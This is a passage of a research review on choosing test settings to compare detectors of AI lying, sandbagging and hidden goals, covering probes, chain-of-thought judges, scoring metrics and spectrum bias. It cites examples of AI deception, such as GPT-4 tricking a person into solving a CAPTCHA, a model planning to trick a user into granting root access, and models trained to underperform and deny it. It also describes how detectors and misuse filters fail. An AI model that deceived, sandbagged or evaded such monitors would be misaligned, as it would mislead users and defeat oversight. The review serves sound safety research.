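# Choosing test settings in which detection methods for AI misbehaviour can be compared

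## What is being compared, and what is a test setting?

A detection method is a procedure for telling whether an AI model is misbehaving, or what its hidden behaviour is. The misbehaviour may be lying, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than the model could) or pursuing a concealed goal. Researchers have built many such methods, mostly for large language models. To compare the methods, researchers run them in test settings, where they have either arranged for the misbehaviour to happen or labelled the cases where it did.

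In a simple test setting, a researcher tells a model to lie about trivia. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, told GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to lie about the capital of France, and it answered "New York City". If a researcher collected a hundred such lies and a hundred honest answers, one detection method might classify 99% of them correctly and another 98%. Both methods can catch a model that lies on request about something everybody knows. But the researcher wanted to know which method to trust with a model that lies for reasons of its own. The scores don't help with that because the setting is at the ceiling, the range of difficulty in which nearly every method succeeds. Scores at the floor, where nearly all methods do no better than chance, would be just as uninformative.

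### The parts of a test setting

"Lying about trivia" is too short a description for someone to repeat the test. They would need to know at least which model to test and whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), since some detection methods analyse that reasoning and can't be used without it.

The target behaviour, meaning the misbehaviour that a method should detect, needs a definition before anyone can label cases of it. Pacchiardi and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model gives the right answer under ordinary questioning, which excludes honest mistakes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus more narrowly on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model can also mislead without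 saying anything false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish fabrication from omission and from true statements whose framing misleads. A method built to catch invented facts may well miss a misleading summary that contains none.

Test settings also differ in how the behaviour came about. In the trivia case it came from an instruction, but it can also come from training or arise without anyone having planted it. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that GPT-4 once got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment.

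A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods on it. The term comes from biology, and the speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to mouse studies, in which a laboratory reproduces a disease to understand it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trains some of its model organisms on chat transcripts in which an assistant displays the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that has it. Models trained in these ways often admit to the behaviour when asked, so a further round of training teaches them not to.

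How dependably an organism shows its behaviour is its expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which the behaviour appears. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

r = P( M(x) ∈ Y(x) ), with x drawn from the prompts that should trigger the behaviour,

where M(x) is the model's output on prompt x and Y(x) is the set of outputs that count as showing the behaviour. They also measure the same rate on prompts from which they have taken the trigger out. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, for instance, trained a model to underperform on maths questions in English and in no other language. If such a model fails 90 of 100 English questions and 5 of the same 100 in French, the researcher has roughly the organism she wanted. If it fails 90 in both languages, she has a model that is bad at maths.

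The trivia test from Cooney and colleagues illustrates a setting's inputs and the source of its labels. They pose each question from a public quiz set twice, once under a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that encourages honesty and once under one that induces lying. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also tell the model to stick to its lie if challenged. The researchers keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and take this as evidence that it believes the correct answer. The labels therefore rest on the instruction and a check of what the model knows. In other settings, they may rest on human review or on what the model writes in its reasoning. Smith and colleagues argue that an evaluation needs examples that can be labelled with confidence. This is hard because such a label is partly a claim about what a model believes.

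A setting also fixes what information the detection method may use. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method can also use its weights and internal activations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make finer distinctions between access to the internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version of the reasoning such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. Even a small decision about access can change the test. If Cooney and colleagues had left the system prompt in the transcripts that one of their methods reads, that method could have found the instruction to lie there.

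The harmless control cases need as much care as the lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters who deny plain facts, such as a flat-earther, and collected honest answers to the same questions from the ordinary assistant. Every false answer therefore follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a method could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. To prevent this, they made another version in which the true and false answers follow the same character prompt. With a model organism, the controls can be questions on which it has nothing to hide. Cooney and colleagues have a model that acts on a belief about the user's gender and denies having one, and their control questions ask whether it knows the user's age or hair colour.

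### Four kinds of detection method

A chain-of-thought judge is a language model that reads another model's reasoning and output and rates whether that model misbehaved. It looks for passages like the example in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), where a model writes that it wants root access to the user's computer and will trick the user into granting it. Cooney and colleagues have their judge rate its confidence that the model is lying on a scale from 0 to 10, and they count 8 or more as a detection. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires readable reasoning and a trustworthy judge.

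A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). In the simplest case the probe is linear. It takes the vector of activations h at one layer and computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where training has set the weights w and the constant b so that lies in the training data tend to score higher than honest answers. One probe in the study by Cooney and colleagues averages this score over all the tokens of the answer. Another puts a question to the model afterwards, "did you lie in the last message?", and takes the activations at the token where the model replies yes or no. Either way the probe returns a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a detection. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that each probe flags 1% of a collection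 of ordinary responses.

Pacchiardi and colleagues devised a classifier that detects lies from a model's answers to follow-up questions, without using its activations. After a statement that may be a lie, they ask the model the same 48 yes/no questions, whatever the statement was. Some concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?") and some are close to nonsense. They reset the conversation to the suspected lie before each question so that one answer does not influence the next. They code the answers as ones and zeros, and a logistic regression uses these to compute the probability that the statement was a lie. Their hypothesis is that a model that has just lied answers such questions a little differently from one that has not.

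The investigator agent is a language model that questions another model and examines it with tools to identify its hidden behaviour. The agent in *AuditBench* can always chat with its target, and Sheshadri and colleagues add one tool at a time. A black-box tool might let the agent write the opening words of the target's reply. A white-box tool might break the target's activations down into interpretable features. The agent works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses at the behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Since the agent stays the same while the tools vary, the comparison measures how much this agent learns from a tool, which may be less than the tool could reveal.

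### Flagging an output and naming a behaviour

The judge, the probe and the follow-up classifier each return a verdict on a particular output, while the investigator agent examines a whole model and returns a description. These are separate tasks, and a score on one cannot be converted into a score on the other.

For flagging, the researcher has already decided what counts as misbehaviour, and the method only has to sort cases. A few hundred answers from a single model make a usable test. For naming, the method has to find out what to look for. Each model organism counts as one case, however many questions the agent asks it, so adding cases takes a lot of work. *AuditBench* has 56 models with 14 behaviours between them, and Sheshadri and colleagues run the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. Naming also has no natural chance level. An agent that is allowed ten guesses and lists flattery,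 self-promotion and other common failings will sometimes be right without having discovered anything. The fair comparison is therefore with a baseline, a simple or established method such as the same agent with access only to the chat.

A lie detector can still help assess a whole model, but only for hidden behaviours that someone thinks to ask about. The tester asks the model whether it has the behaviour and runs the detector on its denial.

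### How the scores work

Suppose a method gives each of 100 lies and 100 honest answers a suspicion score of high, middle or low. The figures are invented.

| Suspicion score | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Middle | 30 | 25 |
| Low | 10 | 70 |

If the researcher decides to flag only high scores, the true positive rate (the share of misbehaving cases that the method flags) is 60/100 = 0.60. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 5/100 = 0.05. The true negative rate is whatever the false positive rate leaves over, here 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates:

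(0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775.

Also flagging middle scores raises the true positive rate to 0.90 and the false positive rate to 0.30, so balanced accuracy becomes (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80. Random guessing would score 0.5. Researchers prefer this measure to plain accuracy because it does not depend on how many lies the test contains. With 10 lies among 1,000 answers, a method that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

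Balanced accuracy does depend on the threshold, as the two results from one table show, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random misbehaving case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The table's 100 lies and 100 honest answers form 10,000 pairs. The lie has the higher score in 60 × 95 + 30 × 70 = 7,800 of them, and the scores tie in 60 × 5 + 30 × 25 + 10 × 70 = 1,750. The AUROC is therefore (7,800 + 1,750 / 2) / 10,000, or about 0.87. A value of 0.5 is again chance, and 1 means that every lie scores higher than every honest answer.

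Despite its AUROC of 0.87, this method is useless to someone who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, because its strictest threshold already flags 5%. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, also warns that a high AUROC does not ensure that a method catches much under a strict limit on false alarms.

### What a comparison is for

Which of these numbers matters depends on how the researcher plans to use the result. Someone choosing a monitor for a deployed model needs to know how rare the misbehaviour is, and the true positive rate at a false positive rate that reviewers can handle. If 10 answers in 10,000 are lies, the method in the table, flagging only high scores, would catch about 6 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 84 would be a real lie. Speed and cost also matter. Developers may also want a detector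 for use during training, and for that purpose the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wants to hear from AI companies whether latency, accuracy or the false positive rate matters most to them.

Someone improving a method mostly needs to know whether the new version beats the previous one. They need a setting that takes little compute to run repeatedly, with other cases held back for the final test. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models for developing tools, and checked quickly whether an early version's output was informative before running the full agent. Imperfect labels do less harm here if the errors do not favour one version. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their role-play prompts may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, and they recommend the trivia test mainly for relative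 comparison and for refining detectors.

A safety claim needs much stronger evidence. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is less than a 5% probability that a certain model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Showing that a detector beats a rival method does not support such a claim. The claim needs an upper limit on the share of lies that the detector misses, and small tests give only loose limits. A detector that misses 3% of lies will still catch 100 out of 100 about one time in twenty. The claim also needs reasons to think that the limit holds outside the test. The lies in the test must have been at least as hard to catch as those that training a frontier model might produce, and the model must not have been making its lies easier to catch because it recognised the test. Cooney and colleagues call high-confidence claims of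 this sort the "strong hope" for lie detectors. Their "weak hope" is that a detector serves as one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is enough for that, even if the detector only picks up something that tends to go along with lying.

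## What can a comparison show when the setting is very easy or very hard?

Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, can be used to work out how much a comparison loses when the setting is close to the ceiling or the floor. It predicts whether a person will answer a question correctly, mainly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Researchers now also apply the theory to language models' benchmark results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that it separates a benchmark's difficulty from a model's capability by putting both on a shared scale. The same approach can be applied to detection methods by treating each method as a person and each lie it has to catch as a question.

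### Ability minus difficulty

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A method succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty of the case. Each extra point of ability multiplies its odds of success by e (about 2.7), however difficult the case is.

If two methods have abilities of +0.5 and −0.5, the better one catches 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62.2% of lies of difficulty 0, and the weaker one catches 37.8%. On much easier lies, of difficulty −4, they catch 98.9% and 97.1%. Their odds of catching a lie differ by a factor of 2.7 at both difficulties (about 90 to 1 versus 33 to 1 on the easier lies), but the gap between their scores shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than 2.

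How many lies does a researcher need before such a gap stands out from luck? If each method gets its own independent sample, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases per method, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At difficulty 0 this gives 7.85 × 0.470 / 0.0600, or about 62 lies per method. At difficulty −4 it gives 7.85 × 0.0393 / 0.000336, or about 920. In 920 easy lies the better method misses about 10 and the weaker one about 27, and the whole comparison rests on those few misses.

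In the Rasch model, the information a case gives about a method's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the method's chance of success on that case. For a method of ability 0, this is 0.25 at difficulty 0 and 0.018 at difficulty −4, so one lie of medium difficulty gives as much information as about 14 easy ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sums this information over a whole benchmark, giving more weight to questions that better separate strong models from weak ones, to show how precisely the benchmark measures models at each level of ability.

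Headroom is how much room a setting leaves for a better method to outscore a worse one. A researcher can estimate it before running anything. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest difference that a fixed set of questions could detect, then deciding whether the evaluation is worth running. Suppose an established detector catches 98% of lies and the researcher has 200 lies for each method. The smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 × √(2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 200), or 3.9 points. Since only 2 points remain above 98%, the comparison would probably fail to detect an improvement even if the new detector were perfect.

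### Guessing makes the floor worse than the ceiling

The Rasch model is symmetric, so lies of difficulty +4 also require about 920 cases per method, and the two methods catch 2.9% and 1.1% of them. Without adjustment, the model suits tasks where luck rarely produces a success. But many settings ask a method to sort an even mix of lies and honest answers, where a coin flip is right half the time. The usual remedy is to add a guessing floor to the model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets this floor to 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options. With two options, "lie" and "honest", the probability of success becomes 0.5 plus half the Rasch probability. The table compares the same two methods with and without the floor.

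| Difficulty | Scores without guessing | Cases per method | Scores with guessing | Cases per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.9% and 97.1% | 920 | 99.5% and 98.5% | 1,860 |
| −2 | 92.4% and 81.8% | 150 | 96.2% and 90.9% | 330 |
| 0 | 62.2% and 37.8% | 62 | 81.1% and 68.9% | 190 |
| +2 | 18.2% and 7.6% | 150 | 59.1% and 53.8% | 1,360 |
| +4 | 2.9% and 1.1% | 920 | 51.5% and 50.5% | 47,000 |

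When methods can score 50% by guessing, a very hard setting is far less informative than a very easy one. The gap between the methods is about one percentage point in both, but scores vary most from sample to sample near 50% and very little near 100%. Guessing also shifts the best difficulty towards the easy side. At a difficulty of −0.5, where the methods score 87% and 75%, about 180 cases per method are enough. Researchers who want to rank methods on yes-or-no verdicts should therefore look for settings where decent methods get around 80% right.

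Even 62 independent cases are a lot for investigator agents. The repeated runs in *AuditBench* reduce the effect of chance on each model's result, but its 56 models still count as 56 cases, not 896.

### Testing both methods on the same cases

These counts assume that each method is tested on a separate set of cases. If both methods are tested on the same cases, neither can benefit from an easier set, and the researcher usually needs fewer cases. The standard test for this design is McNemar's. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that it uses only the cases where the two methods' results differ. If b is the number of cases that only the first method gets right and c is the number that only the second does, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

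Testing both methods on the same lies reduces the sample size more when the same lies are hard for both. Suppose a setting contains equal numbers of lies at difficulties −4, 0 and +4, and there is no guessing. Both methods catch nearly all the easy lies and miss nearly all the hard ones, so their results correlate at about 0.61. Separate samples would need about 440 lies for each method, but a shared sample needs only about 173 in total. Of those 173, the researcher can expect about 26 to be caught only by the better method and 9 only by the weaker one, which gives (26 − 9)² / 35 = 8.3.

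Sharing cases here reduces the number needed by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.61), or about 2.6. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) confirms this relation in 40 pairs of language models. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Detection methods may save less, because the lies that are hard for a method that reads text could well differ from those that are hard for one that reads activations. Sharing cases would save nothing if every lie were equally hard and the methods' errors were otherwise unrelated.

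Testing both methods on the same cases doesn't fix the easy setting either. In the most favourable pattern, the weaker method misses every lie that the better one misses, plus some others. Even then, the two disagree on only 1.8% of lies at difficulty −4. An exact test at the 5% level needs at least six disagreements, even when all are in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03, whereas five would give 0.06). An 80% chance of getting at least six requires about 430 shared lies.

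### Equal scores at the ceiling

Many comparisons use far fewer cases than that. If the two example methods are each tested on 100 lies of difficulty −4, the better one wins about 75% of the time, they tie 14% of the time, and the weaker one wins 11% of the time. With 100 lies of difficulty 0, the weaker method would tie or win in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

Unequal methods often tie at the ceiling, and such a tie is no evidence that they are equal. To support a claim of equality, the researcher has to say how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule it out. If two detectors each catch 98 of 100 lies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so one detector could have a true miss rate of 1% and the other 4%.

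When two detectors both catch every lie, no statistical model can tell them apart, because their data are identical. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated the same problem in exams, where examinees with perfect papers have identical data. The simulation kept the questions fixed and raised the examinees' average ability until a quarter of them answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation fell from 0.545 to 0.276, and the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to 43. A bounded scale, designed as an alternative to the usual one, did no better.

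### How the metric changes the headroom

Some detectors return a graded suspicion score, and reducing it to a yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information in it. For these detectors, the researcher can sometimes get more headroom from the same test by choosing another metric.

Suppose the suspicion scores of honest answers follow a normal distribution, and those of lies follow another with the same variance and a mean that is d standard deviations higher. Then

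AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To flag only 1% of honest answers, the threshold has to sit 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the true positive rate is Φ(d − 2.33). An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33 and a true positive rate of about 50%. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to d = 3.29 and a true positive rate of about 83%. Two detectors that look almost equal by AUROC can therefore differ by 33 points at a strict limit on false alarms.

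The strict metric spreads the methods' scores out, but it also makes each estimate noisier. With 100 honest answers, a 1% false positive rate allows only one to be wrongly flagged, so the threshold depends on one or two unusual cases. With 1,000 honest answers, ten should score above the correct threshold, but by chance seven or thirteen easily could.

Detectors can rank differently by AUROC than by the share of lies they catch at a low false positive rate. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and one detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has equally spread scores for lies and honest answers. It catches 50% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. A second detector's scores are twice as spread out for lies as for honest answers, and its mean score for lies is 3 honest-answer standard deviations higher. Its AUROC is only 0.91, but it catches 63% of lies at the same false positive rate. Real results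 can also differ greatly from what the equal-variance model predicts. In *AgentDecept*, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a threshold meant to flag 1% of neutral turns. A researcher who needs few false alarms should therefore measure the true positive rate directly at the highest false positive rate they can accept.

### What easy, middling and hard settings are good for

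An easy setting can rule a method out with little effort. If simply asking the model catches 97% of lies and a new probe catches 60%, a few dozen lies are enough to show the difference, and the researcher can drop or repair the probe before running a harder test. Easy settings are also useful for comparing methods on speed and price. When every method catches as many lies as its intended use requires, the fastest or cheapest is the sensible choice, so long as the lies in that use are as easy to catch as those in the test.

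Ranking methods by how well they detect misbehaviour requires a setting of medium difficulty, as explained above. But a middling average score is only a rough sign of such a setting. If half the labels were wrong at random, every method would score about 50%, and adding more cases would not separate them. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) therefore recommends checking each item's discrimination (how well it separates strong from weak performers) as well as its difficulty.

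In a hard setting, a researcher can show that no available method is good enough without knowing which is best. Suppose five methods each get 50 of 100 verdicts right on an even mix of lies and honest answers. The 95% interval for each runs from about 40% to 60%, so none of them is likely to have a true accuracy of 80% on such cases. This conclusion holds only if the model really was lying in the cases labelled as lies, since methods also score at chance when there is nothing to find. A hard setting also stays useful for longer, because future methods have room to score higher.

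A setting can have a low average score and still reveal differences. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed the answers of 29 language models to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Mean accuracy was 17%, yet many questions separated stronger from weaker models well. Their estimated difficulties ranged from −2.06 to 5.67, so the set included questions within reach of most models.

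The same can happen near the ceiling. If a setting has 80 lies of difficulty −4 and 20 of difficulty 0, the two example methods score 91.6% and 85.2%, and the 20 harder lies supply almost four fifths of the information. To count the useful cases in a setting, a researcher could borrow a rule from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which counts an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly. But it would be unfair to discard the saturated cases and then compare a new method with the old ones. Each remaining case was missed by at least one old method, so the selection itself lowers the old methods' scores.

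### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers have also run into the problem of easy test settings. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One reason was that the original studies had included too narrow a range of patients and of people without the disease. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test. This problem is now called spectrum bias.

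Medical studies most obviously overstate a test's accuracy when they recruit sick and healthy people separately. The patients then tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* puts it, and the test looks better on both groups than it would in practice. A test setting that compares blatant lies that a model was told to tell with plain honest answers is built in much the same way.

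Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test mostly misclassifies people close to the diagnostic cut-off, because most diseases lie on a continuum and every measurement has some error. A study that excludes those people therefore misses most of the errors. A pregnancy test, for instance, would look more accurate among visitors to an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has true positive and true negative rates of 97% when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic one. In the general population, the rates are 72% and 92%. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection at the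 first set of rates and a 50% chance at the second.

Lijmer and colleagues measured the inflation in a 1999 review of 184 studies of diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports their finding that studies with separately recruited patients and controls overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. A test that is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy has an odds ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 would make it look right for only about 87% of each. The threefold estimate was fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.5.

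Inflated scores harm a comparison mainly when some tests gain more than others. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) found that some tests gain much more. They ran several antibody tests on blood samples from 856 people, drawn from a random sample of residents of one German county, and used a virus neutralisation assay as the reference. They then repeated the analysis without the 241 samples that had intermediate neutralisation values, keeping only clear positives and clear negatives. They had fixed this exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis once. The true positive rates of the four main tests were as follows.

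| Antibody test | All samples | Clear-cut samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Roche spike | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| In-house ELISA | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Removing the borderline samples cut the range between the best and worst test from 12 points to 4. It also put the nucleoprotein test ahead of the spike test, but the reported rates imply that this lead comes from a single positive sample. The spike test's larger lead in the full data is much better evidence.

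### When one scale of difficulty is not enough

All the calculations above with abilities and difficulties assume that a case has the same difficulty for every method. A better method then has a higher chance of success on every case, and a harder setting is harder for every method. Adding a discrimination parameter, the usual next step, doesn't change this. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, a model with higher ability still has higher predicted success on every item, whereas real language models differ systematically in which items are easier for them.

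For benchmarks, treating difficulty as a single dimension sometimes works well enough. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) compared several item response models on the answers of 12 language models and found that the one-parameter model gave the most stable difficulty estimates. The data could not support stable estimates on several dimensions. This supports using the one-parameter model with 12 respondents, but it is weak evidence that only one dimension exists. Comparisons of detection methods often involve fewer than 12 methods, so they are even less likely to reveal a second dimension. Detection methods also differ more than language models do, because they don't all work from the same information.

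*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* instead gives every model and every item a position in a space, and the chance of success falls as the distance between them grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain-of-thought judge and a probe both have ability 2, and that two settings both have difficulty 0. In the first setting, the model plans its lies in its written reasoning, and the judge is at distance 0 from these cases while the probe is at distance 2. Ability minus difficulty minus distance is then 2 for the judge and 0 for the probe, which a logistic curve converts to success rates of 88% and 50%. In the second setting, the model lies without writing anything about it, and the distances and success rates are reversed. Each method averages 69% over the two settings, so a researcher who fitted a single scale would conclude that the methods were equally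 good and the settings equally hard. A researcher who ran only the first setting would report that the judge was far better.

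## When does a setting favour one method over another?

In the example above, the judge and the probe each do well in the setting that gives them more evidence. A researcher would want to know about that difference. But a method can also win for reasons that have little to do with detecting misbehaviour. The setting may contain a clue that happens to correlate with the label, or let a method score well by knowing the right answers. One method may have more access than another, or the researcher may have used one of the methods to pick the cases.

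### Surface clues

When lies and honest answers come from different prompts, as in the flat-earther example, a method may respond to the prompts' length, wording or style instead of the lies.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a perfect score and tries to rule out this explanation. Nyoma asked small open models factual questions directly, and then again inside a fiction game that required a false answer. The detector takes the matrix of hidden states that the model computes, with one row per token, and finds its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure the sizes of the matrix's independent components. It then computes

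residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σᵢ)

and averages this over the layers. A high value means that the eight largest components leave much of the matrix unexplained. On Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, every lie had a higher residual rank than every honest answer, so the AUROC was 1.0.

Residual rank can rise with length. A text of eight tokens has at most eight non-zero singular values, so its residual rank is zero, and a longer text has room for more. Nyoma raises this concern about the finding that residual rank rose further when the models also had to make their lies sound natural, because the prompt that asked for this was also longer. For the basic separation of lies from honest answers, Nyoma ran a control on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which the honest prompts were padded with filler until the lengths matched. Padding raised the average residual rank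 of honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the lies' average of 0.238, and the AUROC stayed at 1.0.

Length therefore does not fully explain the result for that model, but wording could still play a part. Nyoma also trained a probe on lies about geography that scored 1.0 on science and history, but warns that all these lies came from the same fiction-game template. Matching the lengths sometimes made probes fail when they were transferred to a different model family. With lengths matched, the score of one probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, and Nyoma could not tell whether the probe had relied on length or the filler had disrupted Phi-3.

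*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives clearer signs of a probe responding to the prompt. Kumar told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer questions either honestly or falsely, and labelled each answer by the instruction. The models did not always obey, and 29% to 41% of the answers labelled "deceptive" may have been correct. On the largest model, the probe separated these correct answers from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, almost the same as for real lies. The probe may be detecting an intention to deceive, as Kumar notes, but it isn't detecting false answers.

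With such labels, the worse lie detector can score higher. Suppose 35% of the answers labelled as lies are true. A perfect detector of false answers would flag the other 65% and none of the honest answers, so its AUROC would be 0.65 + 0.35 / 2 = 0.825. A probe that detects only the instruction to lie would score 1.0.

Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, and the average AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485. After further training on four of the styles, a probe scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. But the second experiment used a different layer of the model, where the probe scored about 0.92 without the extra training. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer.

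One way to look for surface clues is to run a method too crude to detect the misbehaviour itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used this check on probes that separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were right more than 98% of the time, but a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. The researchers then made the malicious requests harmless but kept their structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions as malicious.

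In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, reports a similar problem in commercial and open-source misuse detectors, which check users' requests rather than a model's behaviour. Its tests, run in January and February 2025, separately varied whether a request was harmful and whether it came inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. Some specialised systems flagged any request in a familiar jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe, and missed harmful questions asked directly. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. If CeSIA had tested only harmful jailbreaks and plain harmless questions, these systems would have looked much better.

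CeSIA's tests are now more than a year and a half old, but *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Removing words associated with attacks made prompt-guard models reject far fewer requests, although the intent of the requests had not changed.

CeSIA's overall score can still reward a method for detecting jailbreaks rather than harm. It gives 25% weight to catching harmful jailbreaks, 25% to catching direct harmful requests and 50% to leaving plain harmless requests alone. Harmless requests inside jailbreaks don't count. If the component for harmless requests is one minus the false positive rate, a system that flags every jailbreak and nothing else scores 0.75 out of 1 without assessing harm.

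### Outside knowledge

Many lie detection settings use false statements about well-known facts, which a judge can catch by knowing the facts. In the trivia test from Cooney and colleagues, almost every false answer is a lie, so fact-checking is enough to catch the lies. Including honest mistakes would separate lie detection from fact-checking. Nyoma used a control of this kind, a model trained to give the same wrong answers without first learning the right ones. Its residual rank was less than half that of the lying model.

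Factual knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal in Aletheia's Quest, a lie detection contest organised by Cadenza Labs in summer 2026. The announcement, *Aletheia's Quest* (Cadenza Labs, 2026), defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Nine independent teams prepared the datasets, and the final ranking was to use the average AUROC on hidden test sets. EleutherAI, a research group whose team led for most of the contest, later published a retrospective.

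Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect model further questions, and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The white-box track also gave access to the suspect model's internals. Detectors ran without internet access and had 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 transcripts. During the contest, teams could test their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table gives the AUROC on each, averaged over the three families of suspect models.

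| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge (black-box) | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' follow-up probe (white-box) | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| EleutherAI's black-box method | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's white-box method | 0.987 | 0.903 |

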